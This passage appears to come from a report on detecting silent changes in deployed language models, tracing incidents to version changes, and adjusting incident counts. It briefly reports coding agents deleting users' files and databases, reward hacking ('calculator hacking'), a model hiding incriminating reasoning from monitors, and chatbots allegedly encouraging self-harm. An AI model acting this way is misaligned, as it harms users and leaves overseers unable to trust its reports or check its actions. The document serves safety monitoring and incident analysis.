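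A simpler test may be enough to detect a complete swap of models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colors, then compare how often it picks each option with how often a trusted copy does. Five questions and 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and detection rates were high across 240 pairings of 16 models. The test is meant to catch resellers that substitute a cheaper model. A customer could use its own earlier results as the reference, but these experiments don't show whether the test would detect a small update to the same model.

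### What an alarm leaves open

None of these tests can identify which part of the system changed. Miao and colleagues got alarms after changing only the configuration around the model, and they write that outside testing alone cannot distinguish a substituted model from added tools, retrieval or other changes in the serving software.

An alarm also doesn't show whether the change matters for safety. One suspected change on Chutes, a hosting company, seems to have been superficial, because the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a far more serious change. They ran long conversations in which a simulated user voiced delusions or conspiracy theories, and tested the same OpenAI endpoint twice, two months apart. The balance between harmful and helpful behavior reversed completely. The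 size of the statistical difference is only a rough guide to a change's importance. Gao and colleagues compared it with differences in accuracy on a programming test and found a moderate correlation (R² = 0.39). Separate tests of the hazards are needed to find out whether a new version is more dangerous.

The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence. A new filter for biology questions would not affect the reply to the test prompt "x". A fault that affects 1% of requests has a 79% chance (0.99²⁴) of missing all 24 of a day's hourly requests. A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognize the test prompt and keep the reply constant. A test of the developer interface also doesn't cover the chatbot app. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much harmful behavior from GPT-4o through the developer interface as in ChatGPT, even though OpenAI offers the endpoint they tested for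 evaluating the chat model.

A customer can reduce these gaps by regularly repeating a fixed set of messages from its own product, including some on sensitive topics, with the same settings each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends two checks that also apply here. One is to compare two samples from an unchanged model, where the difference should be about zero. The other is to state, whenever a test finds no change, how large a change it could have missed. The customer should first check the provider's terms of service. Cohere's, for example, explicitly forbid benchmarking.

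### Opening a new version in the user's records

When a repeat test confirms an alarm, the customer should start a new version in its own records, even if the provider's model name is the same and nobody knows what changed. The customer should also start one when the provider announces a change, even if the test did not detect it.

With hourly requests and runs of 24 responses, the customer may know when the new version started only to within about a day. It should record the last time the responses clearly matched the old pattern and the first time they clearly matched the new one, and mark conversations in between as possibly belonging to either version. If the responses later return to the old pattern, the customer should open a third version instead of reopening the first, because the test can miss a real difference between them and an analyst can still merge them later.

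## Tracing an incident to the change that caused it

When a user reports that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, the developer will want to know whether a recent change caused it. Looking up the configuration that produced the answer narrows the search, but several changes may have been live at once, and the same configuration can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next. An investigation usually needs six steps.

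1. Establish when the harmful response occurred, not when the report arrived.
2. Look up the configuration that produced the response.
3. List every change that was live at that moment, including experiments, partial rollouts and older changes.
4. Replay the conversation many times on each candidate configuration, and on the last one from before the changes.
5. Remove the changes one at a time, and then in combination, to see which removals make the failure rarer.
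6. State how confident the conclusion is.

### The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026

The three changes that Anthropic eventually found behind the complaints about Claude Code had different dates and reached different users.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Models | Sessions it reached | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those on the default setting | Less intelligent answers |
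| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those idle for over an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Any | Worse code |

The dates alone rule out some explanations. A bad session on 20 March could be due to the effort setting but not to the other two changes. On 8 April only the reasoning bug was live. On 12 April none of the three was live, except perhaps on computers that had not yet installed the corrected program. The first step matters because a user might complain on 12 April about a session on 2 April, and an investigator who went by the date of the complaint would look at a period with no known fault.

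Customers who connected their own software to the same models did not have this problem, so Anthropic could immediately rule out the serving software they shared with the affected users.

It was still hard to see three separate causes in the complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that symptoms differed widely depending on when people used the program and which features they relied on. A bug that severely affects a few sessions can also look like a slight decline in all of them. Suppose 5% of 100,000 sessions normally go badly, and a bug raises this to 25% in the tenth of sessions that sit idle for an hour. Bad sessions rise from 5,000 to 7,000, so the overall rate only goes from 5% to 7%, although the affected sessions go badly five times as often and the other 90% are as good as before. If a second change with different dates makes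 some other sessions slightly worse, the overall rate no longer follows the dates of either change. Splitting the sessions by idle time would expose the bug, and the recorded timestamps are enough to do this, but someone would first have to think of idle time as a possible factor.

Anthropic's internal tests failed to stop the three problems for different reasons. The tests showed that medium effort gave slightly worse results, but the company accepted this in return for much shorter waits, which it later called the wrong tradeoff. The reasoning bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by staff. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so tests that started a fresh session didn't trigger it, and some employees were using a different build from the public one. By deleting the reasoning, the bug also stopped the software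 from reusing stored work. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast, which looked like a separate problem. The company took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

The length limits passed because the chosen tests did not measure what the limits damaged. Ablation later revealed a 3% drop on one of the broader tests for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

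A drop of this size is easy to miss. If a model passes 70% of tasks without a line and 67% with it, an investigator needs about 3,800 attempts with the line and 3,800 without it for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, or somewhat fewer if both sets of attempts use the same tasks. False alarms are also a risk. Trying 10 lines on 20 tests gives 200 comparisons, and about 10 will look significant at the 5% level even if no line matters. Anthropic's result is more convincing than a single significant comparison because it appeared in two models, but it still rests on one test.

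### Why safety incidents are harder to trace

The Claude Code failures affected quality, but the same kinds of change can also cause safety failures. A coding assistant that keeps working after losing track of its reasons, for example, might well delete the wrong files. Safety failures are also much rarer, and distinguishing a rate of 4 per million conversations from 10 per million, with the same 80% chance of success, takes about 3 million conversations from each version. Programmers quickly notice bad code and complain, but a person whom a chatbot has drawn into a delusion may see nothing to report.

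In July 2026 OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files while working in Codex, the company's coding agent. According to Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, most cases involved users who had given Codex full access to their computer without a sandbox (an enclosure that limits what a program can reach) or automatic review of its actions. He said the model tried to redirect HOME, the variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* adds that developers also reported losing entire production databases.

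The deletions required both a mistake by the model and permissive settings, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed. Suppose they occur in 10 of every 100,000 sessions that combine the new model with full access, and almost never when either is missing. Going back to the old model would prevent nearly all of them, and so would restricting access. Each factor accounts for nearly 100% of the incidents, so the shares add up to nearly 200%.

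An investigator who removes prompt lines one at a time can also miss a cause. If either of two lines is enough to cause a failure, removing just one changes nothing, and the investigator will wrongly clear both. Anthropic found that the length limits caused damage in combination with other changes to the prompt. Testing all combinations is practical for three changes, which give 2³ = 8 configurations, but ten changes give 1,024. A quicker approach is to switch off half of the changes, see whether the failure persists, and keep halving the set of possible causes. Four rounds are enough to find a single cause among ten changes, though this can fail when the cause is a combination.

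People can also easily blame the newest model for an older hazard. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a user's report from March, describes mass deletion of files under GPT-5.4, also with full access. If the report is accurate, GPT-5.6 may have made such accidents more common, but it did not introduce them. Users can also name the wrong model. In *Bad news*, posted in August, Guillemot (2026) blamed Fable for wiping a development computer, but according to the same thread, Opus 4.8 wrote the deletion script and tested it on the home folder.

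### Attribution when responses are random

Because responses vary from run to run, an investigator usually has to compare how often two configurations fail. Suppose that incidents of one kind rise from 4 to 10 per million conversations after an update, while the users and the way they report problems stay the same. In ten million conversations, the new version causes about 100 incidents, and the old version would have caused about 40. The other 60 are the excess. If r₀ is the old rate and r₁ the new one, then

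excess fraction = (r₁ − r₀) / r₁ = (10 − 4) / 10 = 60%.

This figure describes the 100 incidents as a group. Nobody can tell whether a particular incident belongs to the 60 or the 40, because the old version sometimes failed in the same way.

If the incident rate rises from 4 to 10 per million because of an update, the excess fraction is 60%, but this is the minimum share of incidents that the update caused. The share is exactly 60% only if the update prevented no incidents. If it fixed half of the old failures, leaving 2 per million, and introduced 8 new ones, it caused 80% of the incidents. If it fixed all 4 and introduced 10, it caused all of them. The chance that the update caused a given incident could therefore be anywhere from 60% to 100%.

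The excess fraction is uncertain when counts are small. With 40 incidents in ten million conversations before an update and 100 in ten million after it, the 95% interval for the fraction runs from about 42% to 72%. Counts of 4 and 10 in one million conversations each give the same two rates, but they are also compatible with the update having made no difference.

An investigator can estimate the excess fraction for a single conversation by replaying the incident. The investigator cuts the conversation off just before the harmful response, restores the settings and memory, supplies test copies of the tools (so that nothing sends a real email), and has each configuration write the response many times. Suppose the old configuration fails in 2 of 200 replays and the new one in 12. A gap this wide would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The excess fraction for this conversation is (12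 − 2) / 12, or 83%. The investigator should not count the original response among the 12, because the conversation was chosen for that failure.

A few clean replays prove little, because a failure that occurs 1% of the time has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 replays. Replays can also give wrong results because the test environment differs from the real one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured the size of this effect at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They had a new model write the next response in conversations with an earlier model, then used the results to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

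Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. To find the source of such errors, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. With the model and conversations matched, any remaining gap had to come from the environment, such as tools that behaved differently in the test. These differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

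Before comparing two versions, an investigator can usefully run this check by replaying a sample of ordinary conversations on the configuration that produced them. If the replays fail much less often than the real responses did, the test environment is missing something, and a replay of the incident that doesn't fail means very little.

### When the model has not changed

Three serving faults caused Claude's poor responses in August and September 2025, with no change to the models. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the first fault began on 5 August and at first sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer conversations. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the way the system spreads requests across servers. The share of misrouted requests then grew, reaching 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.

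Both changes contributed to a bad response that day. No request would have gone to the wrong server without the fault of 5 August. If the load balancing had not changed, the share would presumably have stayed near 0.8%, so that change has an excess fraction of (16 − 0.8) / 16, or 95%. But the load-balancing change was harmless in itself, and undoing it would have left the original fault in place, which is why the third step includes older changes.

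The second fault was easier to recognize because it sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a bug in the compiler, the software that translates the model's calculations into instructions for Google's TPU chips. The bug occasionally removed the most likely token from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden it until engineers deleted the workaround on 26 August, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

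Replay is less reliable for faults like these. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change how the compiler bug behaved. Routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the user's next messages tended to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, but an engineer who opened a new session to reproduce a complaint would probably have reached a healthy server. To find such a fault, the investigator has to replay the case on each type of server and hardware.

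Comparing platforms also helps, because when the same model does worse on one platform than on another, the serving software is a more likely cause than the weights. For example, the misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Engineers lacked many of the examples they needed because privacy controls kept them from reading conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic had no clear way to link them to recent infrastructure changes and did not immediately suspect the load balancing.

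### Older causes and degrees of confidence

A cause can also lie in training that several versions share. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins often. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Splitting the responses by personality setting gave the first real clue. The "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

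The Nerdy system prompt explained only part of this. The company found that a reward used to train the personality favored answers with such creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, and that the behavior had spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5, which began training before anyone found the cause, mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. Mentioning goblins is harmless, but a dangerous behavior could spread in the same way, and removing the prompt or feature where it began would not remove it from later models.

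An investigation can also end without finding a single large cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an example. Users had been complaining since mid-September 2025 that Codex was getting worse, and in October OpenAI assigned a team to find out why. The team removed more than 60 feature flags, the switches that turn parts of a program on or off, to reduce the number of possible configurations. It tested every version of the program from 0.40 onward and two months of prompt changes, and upgraded the feedback tool so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware. The team found several small problems, including a bug that made answers switch languages in under 0.25% of sessions, but no single large one.

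The team missed one cause that was present throughout that investigation. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by johnzfitch, describes a security feature that OpenAI had added in version 0.43, released on 1 October. On some computers, it stopped programs that Codex launched from finding the libraries they needed, which made one benchmark run about 11 times slower. The outside developer reported the bug in January 2026, and OpenAI fixed it within a day. OpenAI had tested versions from before and after the change, but presumably on machines without the affected setup. The bug can explain at most some of the complaints, because those from September came before the release.

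An investigator should therefore attach a degree of confidence to each conclusion. Four levels are probably enough.

| Level | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The failure comes and goes with the change, and engineers can explain how | Lost reasoning in Claude Code |
| Probable | Failures are more common with the change, but the mechanism is unclear | Length limits in Claude Code's prompt |
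| Possible | The change was live and could have had this effect, but nobody has reproduced it | The compiler bug in Sonnet 4 |
| Unexplained | No known change accounts for the failures | The general decline that Codex users reported in 2025 |

A developer need not wait for confirmation before acting. Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler problem in Sonnet 4, but it rolled back that model as a precaution, undoing the change that had exposed the bug. Conclusions also need dates because they change. Anthropic's status page listed two bugs on 9 September 2025. Three days later the company added Opus 3 to the affected models, and its postmortem on 17 September described three bugs.

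### Harms that build up across versions

The six steps assume that a single response caused the harm. But some of the most serious allegations against chatbots concern conversations that went on for months, while the developer kept changing the system. The Tech Justice Law Project, a legal advocacy group, has published several complaints against OpenAI, which give only one side's account. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that, after months of increasingly close conversations, GPT-4o encouraged Alice Carrier to kill herself. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges harmful responses both before and after a suicide attempt.

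Both complaints name GPT-4o, but the model has been updated many times, so the name does not identify a specific version. An investigator needs the date of each message to work out which version produced each response.

Two other plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT changed suddenly after long ordinary use. Allan Brooks alleges that he used it for emails and work tasks for nearly two years before it changed "without warning" (Tech Justice Law Project's *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025)). Jacob Irwin, a cybersecurity professional who had used it as a tool for two years, makes a similar allegation about 2025 (Tech Justice Law Project's *Jacob Lee Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025)). The mother of a third man, Austin Gray, alleges that OpenAI loosened ChatGPT's restrictions sometime that year, Courthouse News reports.

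OpenAI could test such claims against its change log. If the tone of one man's conversations shifted in the week of an update, the update may have caused the shift, but so may anything else that happened in his life that week. Private circumstances would be unlikely to explain a shift in thousands of users' conversations in the same week. The comparison should include users who came to no harm, because people who sue are not a representative sample.

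Replaying a conversation can help separate the effects of different versions, provided the investigator starts replays from several points. Suppose a user talked to version A, then B, then C, and came to harm while using C. In replays from the point where B took over, A encourages the user's delusion in 1 of 100 and B in 8 of 100. In replays from the point where C took over, all three versions encourage it in 25 to 30 of 100. By then the accumulated conversation matters far more than the version, and B wrote much of that conversation. Blaming C because it was running when the harm occurred would probably be wrong.

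Even this method can't reconstruct what would have happened with a different version from the start, since the user would have written different messages in reply. Williams and colleagues replayed only one response at a time and, in early experiments, gained little by simulating more. But they were forecasting average rates across many users, which is easier than following one person for months. Memory makes tracing harder still, because the system may carry facts or beliefs from a conversation with A into a new one with C.

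For such cases, the record should list every version the person used, with dates and the amount of use, and mark each point where the conversation got worse. The case is still one incident. Entering it separately under A, B and C would count one injured person three times, while entering it only under C would make the earlier versions look safer than they were.

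## Making incident counts from different versions comparable

A version can have more recorded incidents than its predecessor without being any less safe. More people may have used it, or they may have used it for riskier things. Users may have become more willing to report problems, or the developer may have improved the detector, meaning the software and human reviewers that find incidents in the logs. Once analysts have assigned each incident to a version, they need to remove these four effects before treating a difference in counts as a difference in safety.

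### Choosing a unit of exposure

Dividing incident counts by exposure adjusts for the amount of use, but the result depends on the unit of exposure. Suppose version A of a coding assistant deletes files it shouldn't 40 times, and version B does so 45 times. Each version serves 100,000 people for a week, but B's users start more conversations, and B takes more steps to do each job.

| Unit | A's exposure | B's exposure | A's incidents per million | B's incidents per million |
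|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-week (one person's use in one week) | 100,000 | 100,000 | 400 | 450 |
| Conversation | 1,000,000 | 1,250,000 | 40 | 36 |
| Action (one command or edit) | 20,000,000 | 50,000,000 | 2 | 0.9 |

B deleted files more often than A for the same number of users, but it looks more than twice as safe per action because its many extra steps are mostly harmless and lower the rate.

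The best unit for an incident rate is usually one that the version itself can't inflate. For a coding agent, this might be the job the user asked for. For emotional dependence, it is probably the user-week, because a version that does this harm by keeping people talking also adds conversations to the denominator. Conversations work well for a hazard like dangerous medical advice, where each new question is a separate chance of harm. If versions last less than a week, user-days are better, since many people will use two versions in the same week.

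Whether errors are counted per claim or per response also matters in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. If it had made a few more, its responses would have contained errors more often than GPT-5.4's, even though its individual claims were more likely to be correct.

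### When the kind of use changes

Some conversations are much riskier than others. Suppose versions A and B of a chatbot each handle a million conversations, and a classifier sorts them into ordinary ones and sensitive ones, such as those about self-harm.

| Conversations | A: number | A: incidents | A: per million | B: number | B: incidents | B: per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900,000 | 9 | 10 | 600,000 | 5 | 8.3 |
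| Sensitive | 100,000 | 20 | 200 | 400,000 | 64 | 160 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 29 | 29 | 1,000,000 | 69 | 69 |

B's overall incident rate is more than twice A's, even though B has the lower rate in both groups. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, which occurs here because sensitive conversations are about twenty times as risky as ordinary ones, and B handled four times as many sensitive conversations as A.

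The usual correction, direct standardization, calculates what each version's rate would be with the same mix of conversations. If w is a group's share of the chosen mix and r is the version's rate in that group, then

adjusted rate = sum of w × r over all groups.

With A's mix, B's rate would be 0.9 × 8.3 + 0.1 × 160 = 23.5 per million, compared with 29 for A. With B's mix, A's rate would be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 200 = 86 per million, compared with 69 for B. B's rate is about a fifth lower than A's with either mix.

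The difference between 23.5 and 29 is smaller than its standard error of about 6.7, so it could easily be due to chance and doesn't prove that B is safer. But the unadjusted rates, 29 and 69, differ by about four standard errors, so an analyst who tested only those would have confidently concluded that B was worse.

Standardization can also remove a real effect of B. If B leads people into sensitive conversations, for example by asking about their feelings, it causes part of the change in use. Sorting conversations by the user's first message reduces this problem, because B has not yet replied. Even if B did not cause the change, there were still 69 incidents instead of 29, so the developer may need stronger safeguards for sensitive conversations.

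The way people use chatbots shifts over time. *What ChatGPT Users Want* describes a large OpenAI study that found people increasingly use ChatGPT for personal matters rather than work. Williams and colleagues tracked how often ChatGPT misbehaved in various ways. The median variation while one model was in service was greater than the median change between models, although the largest variations were between models. Some of the variation may come from updates to the system prompt rather than changes in use.

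A developer can avoid the problem by replaying the same stored conversations on both versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares replays by GPT-5.6 Sol with replays by GPT-5.5, rather than with GPT-5.5's real responses, so that flaws in the test environment affect both sets of results. However, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. For rarer harms, the analyst still has to adjust counts of real incidents.

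### When the detector changes

Suppose versions A and B each cause 100 incidents in a million conversations. The detector found 60% of incidents while A was in service, but the developer then improved it, and it finds 90% of B's. The count rises from 60 to 90 with no change in safety.

The remedy is to run the new detector on a random sample of stored conversations from A. The sample has to be large, since 10,000 conversations would contain only about one incident. Rechecking only the conversations that the old detector flagged would leave out the other 30 incidents, which it missed.

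If the developer has already deleted A's conversations, it can run both detectors on B's traffic for a while. The old detector would find 60 incidents for every 90 the new one finds, so the analyst can multiply A's count by 1.5. This assumes that the old detector missed the same share of incidents in both versions.

False alarms can hide a real change in the number of incidents. Suppose a detector finds 90% of incidents but also flags 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations. In a million conversations with 100 incidents, it flags about 1,090, of which 1,000 are harmless. If the next version causes 200 incidents in the same number of conversations, the detector flags about 1,180, which is only 8% more even though incidents have doubled. Human reviewers therefore need to check a sample of the flagged conversations from each version.

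Even an unchanged detector may work less well on a new model. Some of OpenAI's detectors read the model's reasoning as well as its answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra could therefore misbehave as often as Sol and still have fewer recorded incidents. Testing the detector on known cases from each version is one way to check for this. When OpenAI tested its monitor for coding agents on real examples, it classified 97.6% of the clearly serious cases as serious but only 69% of the borderline ones. The count would therefore miss a larger share of incidents from a new version with more borderline failures.

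Public incident databases have the same problem. A tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to classify news and other reports of AI incidents. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) announced that the team had chosen a newer model with revised instructions and would reclassify the whole archive. This is the right approach, but the accuracy of the new labels is hard to judge because two human reviewers who rated the severity of the same 10 incidents reached only "fair" agreement.

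When a safety score changes, outsiders often can't tell whether the system or the measurement changed. In April 2026 OpenAI scored GPT-5.5 at 0.959 on a self-harm test. In July it scored the same model at 0.917 on a test with the same name. The scores of three older models were identical in both reports. OpenAI warns that it may have tested a later version of the model, that scores vary somewhat between runs, and that its graders and datasets change. Any of these could explain the drop.

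### Publicity and late reports

Many incidents come to light only because someone reports them, and drug regulators have long known that such reports are unreliable. *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles* puts the share of adverse drug reactions that go unreported at about 95%. It also notes that French reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, more than doubled after the problem received attention in 2001. A rise in the reporting rate from 5% to 10% doubles the count even if the drug is as safe as before.

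*Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* explains that reports can also increase for similar products that were not in the news, and that they often peak just after a product's launch. A news story about one chatbot might therefore lead to more complaints about its competitors, and a new model might receive many complaints at first just because it is new.

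Companies also differ in how carefully they report. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about devices that use AI. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, but the researchers caution that their makers may simply be more diligent about reporting.

To check whether publicity caused a surge in reports, an analyst can look at reports about older versions. If a newspaper article made users more willing to complain, complaints about conversations from before the article should rise too, though perhaps by less, since people forget. If only the newest version's reports rise, the version itself is a more likely cause. This check requires the date of each conversation, which reports often lack (32% of the device reports had no event date).

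Reporting delays make the newest version look safest. Suppose half of all reports arrive within a week of the incident, 80% within four weeks and all within twelve. Two versions are each in use for one week, and each cause 40 incidents that users will eventually report. If the older version went out of use twelve weeks ago and the newer one a week ago, the developer has all 40 reports for the older version but only about 22 for the newer one.

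The analyst can compare the newer version's 22 reports with the number the older version had at the same age, or divide the 22 by the share of reports expected to have arrived by now, which gives 22/0.55 = 40. Both methods assume that reporting delays have stayed the same, but publicity can shorten them. The second estimate is also rough when counts are small, because each extra report raises it by almost two incidents.

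Some delays last years, as with rofecoxib, a painkiller that increased the risk of heart attacks. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* concludes that European health records could have revealed this risk in 2000 or 2001, about four years before it became visible in spontaneous reports. Many patients who took such drugs already had a high risk of heart disease, so doctors may not have suspected the drug. Reports about chatbots can also come late. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file new mental health cases, which presumably concern conversations from well before the filing.

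### OpenAI's figures on mental health conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares versions of ChatGPT's default model on three hazards. It mainly compares the GPT-5 version of 15 August 2025 with an update released on 3 October.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users with possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
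| Messages with possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired responses in live use, compared with August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired responses as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Share of difficult test cases passed, August → October | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |

Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, the first row corresponds to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning or intent.

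OpenAI counts a response in live use as "undesired" if it doesn't fully comply with the company's own guidelines, whether or not it harmed anyone. OpenAI used its own system to find the relevant conversations. Psychiatrists and psychologists separately reviewed more than 1,800 responses and agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the measure. For psychosis and mania, failures fell by almost 90% on the difficult test cases (from 73% to 8%) but by 65% in live use. The clinicians' figure of 39% is not directly comparable with either, because their baseline was GPT-4o.

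OpenAI published no margins of error for the live figures and did not say how many undesired responses it had found. It warned that even an accurate detector may raise more false alarms than true ones when cases are this rare. If the detector wrongly flagged 1 in 20,000 ordinary messages, false alarms would make up half of the 0.01% of messages that showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI also introduced other safeguards alongside the new model, so the model may not explain the whole fall in undesired responses about self-harm.

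Later comparisons use different measures. In November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* reported early results from A/B tests, in which some users get the new model while others keep the old one. If the company assigns users at random and applies the same detector to both groups, this design largely removes all four effects. But the tests were small and undesired responses were rare, so most results had low statistical confidence. The exception was that GPT-5.1 Thinking improved on emotional reliance, while GPT-5.1 Instant may have become worse on it.

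OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that new safety measures had improved safe responses by 39% in difficult cases involving suicide and self-harm. That figure comes from internal tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, not from live use.

The July forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol is closer to a rate in live use. OpenAI expected disallowed mental health responses to fall from 0.03% of responses with GPT-5.5 to 0.02% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Combining this forecast with the 65% reduction from October would be a mistake, because the 0.03% is three times the share of all messages that showed signs of psychosis or mania in October 2025. Unless such conversations had become much more common, the two figures must use different definitions or cover different users. OpenAI had also changed its method so much since April that it could not check its earlier forecast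 for GPT-5.5.

In August, tests and live use gave different results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the share of rule-breaking responses in difficult simulated conversations about self-harm rose from 3.3% with GPT-5.5 Instant to 9.9% with an updated GPT-5.6 Sol. The company saw no increase in its live experiments, but a small experiment could easily miss one.

By September, OpenAI was using "safe completion rate" as its main measure and again warning readers not to compare scores across reports. It could still build a continuous series by running its current detector on stored conversations from each earlier version. It has done something similar with tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes two tests created after the August 2025 model came out, and the company ran them on that model too to compare the two versions.

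## Deciding which versions' evidence can be combined

Even when two versions' counts are comparable, adding them together makes sense only if the change between versions left the risk about the same, which may be true for some hazards and not others. When Anthropic retrained its biology filter in August 2026, any record of dangerous biology answers from Fable 5 more or less had to start again, but earlier data on deleted files were probably as good as before. A single decision for the whole system would either discard useful file data or keep outdated biology data.

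Overall scores hide the same differences. Chishti and colleagues cite earlier work on "negative flips", where a newer model does worse on particular tasks even though its average score is higher. In their own small trial, Claude's database and login functions stayed stable from one model to the next, but tasks that required a strict data format often failed. They recommend that a business set a separate threshold for each risk category and hold back any update that misses even one.

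*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) also treats each of its six categories as a separate test objective: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability after changes, and misuse. These categories are probably too broad for incident data. "Harmful advice", for example, covers both encouraging self-harm and recommending the wrong dose of a drug, and a single prompt edit could make one rarer and the other more common.

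### Three questions about each change

For each hazard, the analyst can ask three questions about the change that separates two versions.

1. Could the change affect how this failure arises?
2. Does a bridging test, which puts the same situations to both versions, show that they behave alike?
3. Do people use the two versions in comparable ways?

If the change clearly can't affect the failure, the analyst can skip the bridging test. But it is easy to be wrong about this, as Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, found in 2025. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, when a car had stopped for a school bus, its software sometimes treated it as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo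 describes the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. An engineer who checked only whether the release changed the rules for school buses might well have missed the problem.

It is therefore safer to assume that a change matters unless there is a specific reason why it can't. For example, the image-encoding fix in GPT-6 Sol is easy to rule out for text-only conversations, which contain no images. It is harder to rule out an effect from further training, because training could have changed any part of the model's behavior.

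Differences in use can matter as much as differences in software. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) estimates that Waymo's cars had 2.9 reported crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 10.2 in Austin between June 2025 and April 2026. If Waymo had tried a new release only in Austin and compared it with an old one in Phoenix, the new release would have looked 3.5 times as dangerous even if both drove identically.

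Standardization can correct for this when both versions have driven in both cities, but not when a kind of use is entirely new. Waymo leaves freeways out of its published comparison with human drivers because it has driven relatively few miles on them. In November 2026, days after California barred its cars from freeways, it issued two recalls, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). No number of miles on city streets could have shown how the cars would handle a closed freeway lane. Similarly, a chatbot's record from before it gains a new tool can't show how it will use that tool.

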